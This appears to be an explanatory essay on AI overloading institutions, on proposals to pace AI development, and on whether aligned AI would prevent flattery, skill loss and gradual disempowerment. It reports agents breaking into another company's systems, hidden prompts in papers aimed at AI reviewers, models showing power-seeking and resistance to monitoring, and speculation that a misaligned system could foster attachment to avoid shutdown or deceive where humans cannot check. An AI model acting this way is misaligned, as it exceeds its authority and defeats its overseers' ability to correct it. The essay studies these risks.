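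One thought experiment illustrates why institutions would find superhuman output hard to manage. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Manhattan Project would have begun only three or four months before Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother the president during the crisis, later thought the administration would probably have acted more aggressively with 24 hours instead of 13 days.

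According to a summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by the research group Forethought, the world would have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. This depends on how much human deliberation limits an institution's speed. AI can shorten the reading and drafting, but jurors still have to hear the evidence, voters need time to change their minds, and a side effect that takes five years to appear can't be observed sooner.

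The thought experiment also speeds up everything except the people. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days because leaders needed time to think and exchange messages. Faster laboratories would have forced them to decide sooner only if the new weapons acted faster or a rival could gain a decisive lead within days.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, but reply that others will arrive before it does, and that some agreements, such as one to share power, are feasible only if people start work on them beforehand. They want governments to remove rules that needlessly hinder their own use of advanced AI, and to start early on law for new subjects, such as property claims in space. They consider an intelligence explosion more likely than not this century, and think most preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary. That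 is true of a study of space law, but less so of reorganising a civil service.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a licensing office can decide 100 cases a month and receives 100. Then applicants get an AI that fills in the forms, and applications rise to 150 a month. The office falls behind by 50 cases a month, so after a year 600 are waiting and a new applicant will wait six months for a decision. If the office then raises its capacity to 160, it shrinks the backlog by only 10 cases a month and needs 60 months to clear it. To catch up within a year, it would have to decide 200 cases a month, twice as many as at the start.

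Few offices would let the queue grow for so long. They can charge a fee, turn some applicants away, or spend less time on each case. If the original staff decide all 150 cases, each case gets two-thirds of the time it used to. This prevents a queue but leads to more mistakes, which are harder to count than waiting cases.

The office could also use AI to check the applications. Suppose a program settles nine cases in ten and passes the tenth to the staff. The staff then have to decide only 60 of the 600 waiting cases and 15 of each month's 150 new ones, so they catch up within a month. But if applications later rise to 1,500 a month, the staff will again receive 150 a month and fall behind. As long as people have to decide a fixed share of cases, automated checking lets an office handle many more applications but doesn't remove the limit.

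Quality depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the writer. If one application in ten has a serious fault and the checker misses one fault in ten, 1% of applications get through with a fault. A checker built on the model that wrote the applications might share its blind spots. If it missed half of the faults, 5% of applications would get through with one.

Automated checking works best when a computer can settle the question exactly, as Lean does for proofs, or when a mistake does little harm. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam and other malicious email. Few people mind if it occasionally loses a newsletter, but a court that lost one appeal in a thousand would do serious harm.

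### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of an overloaded institution. It studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before they take effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

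The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
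| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company avoided an ever-growing queue largely by letting changes bypass its human reviewers. Overall delay fell after its peak, but careful review remained slower than before the surge. The time within which nine out of ten changes were finished peaked at about 66 hours for all changes. For changes that a person had commented on, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

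Mistakes did not visibly increase. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Much of the earlier reviewing may have been unnecessary. But these measures would miss a security hole that nobody had found, or code that no employee understood well enough to change. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

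This company was also enthusiastic about AI tools and set no limit on spending for them, so the surge may be smaller elsewhere. Complaints about review are common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) includes a post titled "AI Hasn't Made Developers Faster, It's Made Their Review Queues Longer!" However, programmers who are satisfied with their queue have less reason to write about it.

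### Security flaws

A company can limit what its own staff produce, but volunteers who maintain free software have to deal with whatever strangers send them. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, and used to offer rewards for reports of security flaws. He has written that the share of genuine reports fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025, as people sent in plausible AI-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist. He ended the rewards in January 2026.

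Better AI reduces the number of false reports but not necessarily the amount of work. In autumn 2025 a researcher using more capable AI tools sent Stenberg's team a list that led to dozens of real repairs. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that more than 99% of them had no patch yet. Most of the discoveries were very recent, so this figure exaggerates the delay. But somebody has to confirm each flaw, then write and test a repair, and every user has to install it. According to Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, organisations fully repaired only 54% of the known flaws it tracked in equipment such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days.

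A modest rise in volume is enough to cause trouble. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a database that rates the severity of reported flaws, which helps companies decide what to repair first. In March 2025 it said that reports had risen by 32% in 2024. Its backlog was still growing, although it was working about as fast as it had before a slowdown in early 2024. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every report in full and began to prioritise the most dangerous flaws, including those attackers were already using. AI probably caused little of the 2024 increase, which came before the best flaw-finding models.

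### Journals and conferences

NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on machine learning, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Much of that growth reflects the popularity of the field. To isolate the effect of AI, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) compared researchers who appeared to have started using language models with similar researchers who had not. Those who appeared to use the models posted about a third more papers in a large online archive for physics and computer science, and over 50% more in archives for biology and social science. The study also found that complex prose, which used to indicate a better paper, tended to indicate a worse one when AI had helped write it, so editors with too much to read lost a quick way to sort papers.

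GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found more than 100 invented references in about 50 of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025, roughly 1% of the total. Several reviewers had read each paper and missed them. An invented reference suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked carefully, though it doesn't make the paper's results wrong.

Some reviewers now leave the reading to AI as well. Pangram Labs, another seller of detection software, estimated that 21% of some 76,000 reviews for a 2026 conference were written entirely by AI. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable reviews.

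AI can also improve reviews while leaving the judgement to people. In a randomised trial at the 2025 edition of the same conference, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues had an AI point out vague or mistaken comments to reviewers. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, usually making them more specific. The feedback may improve reviews, but it doesn't give reviewers more time.

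### Courts

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI. He was adding about two cases a week in early 2025 and two or three a day by the autumn, and the list passed 1,000 in the first half of 2026. In a 2025 London case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited in a claimant's papers did not exist. The claimant had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had not checked it.

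Specialist tools made mistakes too. Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested AI research tools from the two biggest legal publishers and found that between 17% and 33% of answers contained false or unsupported claims. They tested 2024 versions, and newer ones are probably better. In October 2025, two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders full of errors.

Charlotin's list includes only errors that a court noticed, and it does not show how many extra cases AI has brought. A near-omniscient machine would not invent precedents, so this kind of overload should fade as AI improves. But such a machine would also let a tenant who can't afford a lawyer file a sound claim against her landlord. That would be good for her, and perhaps for justice overall, but it would add to the court's caseload.

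### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society will mostly have time to adjust. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call those technologies normal too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating steps that others tend to merge. In Narayanan's World Bank slides on the subject, invention produces a new method, innovation turns it into products, and diffusion follows as individuals try the products and organisations adapt. A laboratory can speed up invention enormously without changing diffusion. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.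 In a 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Experiences like this make hospitals more careful about the next program. On this view, slow institutions delay the adoption of AI, and AI cannot easily outpace them because most of its uses have to go through them. Fortune (2025) describes a less deliberate delay, in which many AI projects stall because organisations add the tool to existing routines without deciding who is accountable for its mistakes.

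The code review study partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The company wanted AI, paid for as much as anyone could use, and still needed ten months to double its output. Developers produced about 12% more when they first started using the tools, and the rest of the increase came gradually. The gains were also much larger in newer codebases than in old ones, where the estimated effect was small enough to be due to chance.

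Some institutions have fallen behind and then caught up. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange more than doubled between 1965 and 1968, and clerks who delivered paper share certificates by hand could not keep pace. More than a hundred brokerages failed or merged in the aftermath. But the industry bought computers and in 1973 opened a central depository, so most trades needed only a change in the accounts. The exchange now handles far more shares in a day than it did in a month in the late 1960s. Airlines did even better, becoming safer while air traffic grew enormously. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

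Both successes took years or decades, and the institutions could learn from failures before the technology changed again. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of change, institutions may not have time to do that.

Slow adoption also protects an institution only from technology it chooses to use. A hospital can wait for better evidence before it buys a diagnostic program, but a court has to accept a valid claim however little effort it took to write, and Stenberg could not stop people from using chatbots to hunt for flaws. Courts, journals and volunteers are in trouble because the people who write to them have adopted AI faster than they have. AI companies also don't have to wait for anyone else before using their models to build the next ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits hospitals and factories better than it fits AI companies or institutions that receive AI-written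 submissions.

Slow regulation can also do harm. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares AI policy to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Yet where AI speeds up other sciences, he worries more about regulators delaying the benefits than about them missing a danger. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European system, and he expects a surge of AI-designed drugs would "jam or overload" it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests. If he is right, patients could die while cures for their diseases await approval.

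### Slowing AI down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with a count that puts the signatories at about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

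The signatories mainly feared that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wanted the option of more time for dealing with new risks, for security and for oversight. Giving courts or schools time to adapt was not an explicit aim, though it could count as dealing with new risks. Anthropic came closer in its endorsement, where it spoke of pacing AI "so society can prepare". Altman said much the same after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world may need "enough time for society to harden". Given the break-in, he probably meant better defences more than time for people to adjust their lives.

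Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower progress now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access much like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment. He gave adaptation one sentence, saying that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that more time for public debate would be good. A group of state legislators, in a letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly website (2026), also asked companies to agree on a framework for pacing,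 again on grounds of alignment and safety.

What needs to slow down depends on the reason for slowing. To prevent loss of control, companies would have to limit what they build, since the agents that caused the July break-in were running inside OpenAI's own tests. Delaying releases might be enough if the goal is only to give institutions time. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. That would relieve courts and journals for a while, but only a few companies would have the most capable systems.

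Governments can also slow the effects of AI rather than AI itself. In his June essay, Amodei suggested insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, partly to give people time to work out how to live with purpose. Those proposals address adaptation more directly than anything in the September essay.

The most common objection to pacing is that a company or country that slows down alone will lose to one that does not. The signatories made this point when they asked for international tools. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had made agreement with China harder by insisting that it must not overtake the United States, and he supports restricting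 its access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Even American companies may find it hard to agree, because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

Romero notes that some people read the essay as marketing before Anthropic goes public. A leading company can gain from rules that keep its rivals from catching up, which is a reason to examine the details of any limit, but the dangers could still be real.

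Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Soares called the July letter "softpedaling" and doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain a self-improving machine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, but called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could file the required risk reports without meaning what they said, and that evaluators had not received the full access companies promised.

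Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If slower AI development delayed such cures by two years, people who fell ill in that time could die while everyone else gained time to prepare.

Extra time helps institutions only if they use it to increase their capacity. If slower progress reduced arrivals at the licensing office from 150 cases a month to 120, and the office still decided only 100, it would have a backlog of 240 after a year instead of 600. In June 1968, the New York Stock Exchange began closing on Wednesdays so that clerks could catch up, but the value of undelivered shares kept rising and passed $4 billion that December.

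## Would a well-aligned AI prevent these harms?

Institutions would need less extra time if a well-aligned AI could prevent these problems for them, as Amodei hopes. Some people think it obviously would, because an AI that leaves the people it serves worse off is by definition not aligned. They conclude that solving alignment would also solve problems such as loneliness among chatbot users and the loss of skills among doctors.

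The claim that a well-aligned AI would prevent these harms depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system never does harm on balance, the claim is true but gives no reason to think anyone can build such a system. If "aligned" means something that engineers might achieve fairly soon, an aligned AI could still cause many of these harms.

### What "aligned" can mean

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, uses the word "aligned" narrowly. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, so Christiano would still call an AI aligned if it bought its owner apples because it wrongly believed that he prefers them to oranges. He would put the mistake down to poor knowledge.

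A more demanding standard is that an AI should serve its user's informed, long-term interests. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is actually in box B. A friend who knows this doesn't help Fred by handing him box A. This case is easy because Fred would change his mind as soon as he heard the truth. A student who asks an AI to write her essay is a harder case, because she already knows she will learn less and wants the essay anyway.

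Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a far more ambitious target, in which a superhuman AI would do what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they would like to be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would act only to the extent that most people's idealised wishes agreed. It says the target is for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with something so complicated, and nobody is in that position today.

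These standards call for different responses to the student's request. An AI that follows her intentions would write the essay, while one that serves her interests might help her plan it and leave the writing to her. An AI that serves humanity's considered wishes would also have to consider her classmates, because the essays they wrote themselves would look worse beside a machine's.

Christiano's definition also doesn't specify whose intentions count. The operator of a chatbot may be the company that sells it. If the company wants more conversation, a chatbot that flatters users to keep them chatting is aligned with the company.

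### Which harms would remain?

Few of these systems exist to test, so the answers below are judgements that follow from the definitions. They assume that the AI is both competent and well motivated.

| Harm | AI does what its user intends | AI serves its user's long-term interests | AI does what humanity would want on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and encouraged delusions | Remains if the user wants agreement | Mostly prevented | Mostly prevented |
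| Unwelcome truths about oneself | Reduced if the AI asks first | Mostly prevented | Mostly prevented |
| Loss of skill | Remains | Reduced, unless rivals who practise less get ahead | Reduced |
| Exposure to employers or the state | Remains | Remains when the employer or state is the user | Probably reduced |
| Persuasion for someone else's benefit | Remains | Remains when the persuader is the user | Mostly prevented |
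| Overloaded courts and journals | Remains | Remains | Reduced |
| Loss of a useful role | Remains | Mostly remains | Depends on whether people would want the AI to hold back |
| Pain of being surpassed | Remains | Mostly remains | Partly remains |

An AI adviser that served its user's interests would prevent most harms that arise between the two of them. It would not praise a sleepless man's theory about signals from his neighbours, because it would consider how he would be doing in a month. Harms to other people are harder to prevent this way. A landlord's AI might serve the landlord well by finding out which applicants are likely to fall ill, so that the landlord can reject them.

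Even the most ambitious alignment target would not settle every dispute. Some mathematicians would like the answer to every open problem immediately, while others want to spend years working them out themselves. If they still disagreed after reflection, the AI would have no shared wish to act on, and withholding the proofs would be no more neutral than releasing them.

### Protecting people from their own requests

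Serving someone's interests sometimes means refusing what she asks for. Overriding a person's choices for her own good is paternalism, and many people would rather live with the harm than accept it.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) aims to get the benefits without the paternalism. The paper, whose contributors include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that developers build systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. It compares today's safety research to early psychology, which learned a great deal about mental illness but could not learn from that alone what makes a good life. Models have gone from refusing almost no harmful requests to refusing more than 97% of them, but a model can refuse every such request and still flatter its users. The paper suggests that a model trained towards good habits might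 not develop faults such as flattery, so developers would not have to correct each one separately.

Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them, to avoid imposing one idea of the good life. A user could choose a system that simply follows instructions, or authorise one to hold her to her longer-term goals. For example, she might tell her AI on Monday never to write her messages to her sister, then ask it to write one on Friday, when she is upset and tired. If it refuses, it is enforcing her own rule, which is much easier to defend than enforcing one the company chose for her.

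But she may have had good reason to change her mind by Friday. One compromise would be to let her cancel the rule at any time, effective the next day. This would not help people who never set a rule. When people in Ibrahim's study compared three chatbots, more than half preferred to continue with the flattering one. If companies let users choose, many may choose the system that harms them. Laukkonen and colleagues do not claim to have a complete solution.

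An AI that sometimes overrules people for their own good may also be harder to correct when it is wrong. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested a version of this problem in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* by training language models on three sets of principles. The first described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, with dignity and projects of its own. The second described a subordinate agent that accepts human authority, and the third contained general rules about being helpful and harmless. The researchers then measured how readily each model endorsed or showed traits that would be dangerous in a superhuman system, such as seeking power or resisting monitoring. They also measured how easily people could get it to help with harassment, weapons or crime.

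Models that received more virtue training showed more of the dangerous traits, though they were very good at refusing to help with ordinary wrongdoing. The subordinate models showed the fewest dangerous traits but were the easiest to misuse.

These models were far from superhuman, and the virtuous agent, whose principles included autonomy and self-worth, unsurprisingly valued its independence. A model that learned to care about its users without learning to value its own projects might behave differently. Still, the subordinate models illustrate a drawback of obedience, because a system that never overrules anyone will also help a jealous husband read his wife's messages.

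### Can human values fail?

All three standards assume that people have wants or interests that an AI could serve. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose posts appear on AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, doubts that these are as reliable as they seem. He began with a known weakness of machine learning, which is that a program can work well on inputs like those in its training but go badly wrong on others. For example, an image-recognition program that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can call a panda a gibbon after changes too small for a person to see.

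In 2018 Dai argued that human values probably have a similar weakness. People formed them in a narrow range of conditions, and powerful AI could quickly take people outside that range. An AI that meant well could do this by accident, for example by giving people power faster than their moral judgement could develop, or by inventing pleasures that some part of the mind can't resist. If someone asked for help with a moral question, it might sincerely offer an extremely persuasive argument that was wrong.

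Dai gives the example of a man who finds that creatures that seem to be conscious have evolved in a game on his very powerful computer. Is he allowed to switch the game off? Does it matter if he saves it first but never intends to restart it, or if another computer is running an identical copy? Most people's intuitions give no clear answer, because nobody has faced such a choice.

Other people could also use their AI systems to deliberately corrupt someone's values. Dai thinks this would be easier to do than to defend against. A manipulator can check whether the victim has accepted the new belief, and can use that feedback to train a machine to manipulate better. A defensive system has to tell manipulation from a good argument, and nobody knows how to define the difference. Someone with simple, fixed values could tell her AI to block every message that might change them, but someone who hopes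 to become wiser would lose conversations she might learn from.

One objection is that a person's values can't be wrong by their own standard. If someone comes to love a new pleasure, it is hard to say what mistake he has made. Dai replies that judgements made far outside familiar conditions may be close to random, so an AI has no good reason to treat them as what the person really wants. This reply is convincing if rewording the question would change the answer of the man with the game, but less so for a person who has lived with a new pleasure for years, understands how it works, and is still glad of it.

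Critics also point out that people can reason as well as feel. People have used reason to cope with cities and spacecraft, which our ancestors never encountered, and they often become suspicious of arguments whose conclusions feel monstrous. Dai accepts that reason and instinct check each other but says that both can fail at once, as they do in cults. The persuasion experiments give his argument only limited support, because most of the AI's effect on opinions disappeared within a year. Nobody has measured how well deeper values hold up, so his argument remains a plausible analogy.

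If he is right, reflection may not be a safe guide either. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wants to settle an abstract question about a simulation. If learning more would turn the hunter into someone like the scientist, it is unclear why an AI should give the hunter what the scientist wants.

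A cautious AI could avoid irreversible steps until people better understood what they value. Dai objects that the AI can't tell which changes matter without already knowing what people value. But some cases are clear even without a complete theory of value. For example, an AI could tell that it should not edit everyone's brain now.

### Many obedient systems

Many of the remaining harms come from interactions between systems that each serve their own users well. Suppose two insurers each make a profit of 50 and pay people to check their AI's decisions. If one drops the checks, it settles claims faster and takes 10 in profit from its rival, but loses 6 to mistakes that nobody catches. It ends up with 54 and its rival with 40. If both drop the checks, neither gains on the other, but both still lose 6 to mistakes, so each ends up with 44.

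Each insurer makes more money by dropping the checks, whatever its rival does. An AI that faithfully served either company would therefore recommend dropping them, although both companies would do better if both kept them. Making each system more loyal to its owner would not be enough to solve this problem. The companies could solve it with a binding agreement, which their AI systems might help them negotiate.

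*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system, whether a machine, an economy or a government, gives people what they want. People keep economies and governments aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting and boycotts, and partly without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century.

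People could lose influence over companies and governments even if no AI sought power. A woman can buy coffee because thousands of people found it worthwhile to grow, ship and sell it, and she can pay for it because someone finds her work useful. If AI did the work instead, by default less money would flow to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens. As companies became wealthier, they could do more to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

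Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are rich by today's standards but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think either outcome could become permanent, and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

Gradual loss of control would also be hard to spot by testing AI systems one at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as unintended, involving many systems and no single defining event. Remedying it therefore depends mostly on how societies adopt AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

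Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, finds much of this unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he points out that people own the machines. If wages disappear, the income goes to owners, who can have AI invest it for them. This would leave a few people extremely rich and many with little influence, but it would not disempower everyone. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

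He also doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would let themselves lose power, since they would have truthful superhuman advisers to warn them. He thinks these leaders could coordinate because there are few of them. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though engineers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is one man's estimate after a couple of days' work. His own milder scenario would still be a disaster for most people.

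Defenders of the paper reply that legal ownership may not bring control. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully, since Charles I was executed and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered it. Another reply is that relying only on ownership for income is risky. A worker who loses her savings to theft or a bad government can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends can't.

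*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), another critique, points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If a financial crash or a war interrupted progress, governments might have time to change course, but they might also face more pressure to automate.

Some critics question whether losing power would be so bad. Davidson compares human leaders to a ten-year-old making big decisions, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to an aligned AI that would do better. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit (2025), notes that aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution and that most people don't regret it. But the aristocrats' descendants could find other work and vote, whereas people with nothing to offer the machines would depend on the goodwill of the machines or their owners.

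### Living beside a superior mind

People might also suffer from the mere existence of a superior mind, even one that treated them well. Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) examines this possibility using the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its people live in perfect health for about four hundred years and can have almost anything they ask for. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the society, mostly with good intentions.

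Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the godlike lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help defeat a witch, but Aslan does the real work and they are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky asks whether readers would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds to replace them as the main characters. The people of the Culture justify their easy lives by helping less fortunate civilisations. Yudkowsky thinks this can't give their lives meaning, because the Minds would do the job better and there might one day be nobody left to rescue.

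He leaves room for people to build something cleverer than themselves, but suggests that the first superintelligence should, if possible, have no consciousness, so that it would be a powerful process and not a new person who overshadows everyone. People could then gradually become more intelligent and decide later what other minds to create. New minds could also have a different emotional make-up, so that living beside a superior mind wouldn't trouble them.

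An unconscious machine would solve only part of the problem. Few people think the Go program KataGo is conscious, but students still learn from it instead of from a teacher, and Lee Sedol felt that being number one had lost its meaning. A superintelligence would also have to stay out of some activities to leave people something to do. Yudkowsky suggests keeping superintelligences off the "local playing field". He also thinks people in danger should get help as fast as possible, so the machine could cure diseases and then leave most other things to people. Doctors would lose their present role, but few would want their patients to stay ill so that they could keep it.

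One reader pointed out that people would not all improve themselves at the same speed. Someone would want to become a superintelligence immediately, and would then overshadow everyone else just as a Mind would. Another reader thought that people need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. A superintelligence that acted only as a guard might meet both objections, but it would have to limit how fast people could improve themselves, and some would resent that limit more than being outclassed.

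### How the two dangers feed each other

People who depend heavily on AI are worse at noticing when it pursues aims of its own. An adviser's honest mistakes are spread across many kinds of questions, so even an expert who is out of practice will catch some. A misaligned system could limit its deception to questions she can no longer check. Institutions face the same problem on a larger scale. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too much at once, for close human oversight, and a company that insisted on such oversight might lose business to a rival that did not.

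Users' attachment to an AI system makes it harder to withdraw. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and many users protested that they had lost a friend. The company brought it back for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until the following year. Users campaigned for GPT-4o without the model planning it. A misaligned system trying to avoid shutdown could encourage such attachment on purpose, which might be easier than escaping its maker's computers.

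Fear of misalignment can also make other harms worse. If that fear leads a few companies to keep the most capable systems to themselves, governments can watch those systems more easily, but everyone else becomes more dependent on the companies.

One proposed remedy for both dangers is a corrigible AI, which accepts correction and doesn't resist being changed or switched off. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a reader argues that a strong form of corrigibility would prevent gradual disempowerment because it would keep people able to steer. That depends on what "able" means, since people may have a working off switch and still be unable to use it if their hospitals and power stations can't run without the system.

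### Which problem should come first?

Those who put misalignment first argue that extinction can't be undone. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect present methods to lead to extinction, are the clearest example. Davidson is less pessimistic but has similar priorities. He thinks it might be too late to stop a takeover by the time it was obvious, whereas people would have time to respond to gradual harms as they appeared. Aligned AI could also help them respond.

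This strategy assumes that people would still be able to recognise the harm and act on it. If Dai is right about values, or Kulveit and colleagues about power, gradual harms could weaken the abilities people would need to respond late. Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks other failures could come earlier and faster, but that gradual disempowerment would still threaten worlds that survived them, and he knows of no good solution.

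People who prioritize the harms that obedient AI systems can cause point out that some are already happening. Students using AI have learned less, chatbots have encouraged people's delusions, and mathematicians have seen AI solve problems they had worked on for years. Researchers can measure such harms now and test remedies. The same is increasingly true of misalignment, although nobody can safely stage a takeover by a superhuman machine to study it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

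The dispute depends partly on whether the gradual harms would last. To use made-up figures, suppose there were a 5% chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone, and a 50% chance that obedient AI would make every life 5% worse. If the gradual harm were permanent, its expected loss would be 2.5% of all the good in the future, compared with 5% for extinction. If people could undo the harm within fifty years, its expected loss would be tiny by comparison. If the harm included people permanently losing control of their future, it could be nearly as bad as extinction, and also more likely. People who agreed on the figures might still disagree about where extra effort would achieve more.

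The two sides agree on much of the practical work. Training a model not to flatter people makes it a better companion and more likely to give its overseers unwelcome information. People who keep their own skills live more independently and are better at inspecting AI systems. The sides compete more directly for politicians' attention, since a government that spent the next two years negotiating a treaty on superhuman AI would have less time for its schools and courts. Schools can't easily wait, because a child who started secondary school in 2026 will leave in about 2033, whether or not anyone has solved alignment.
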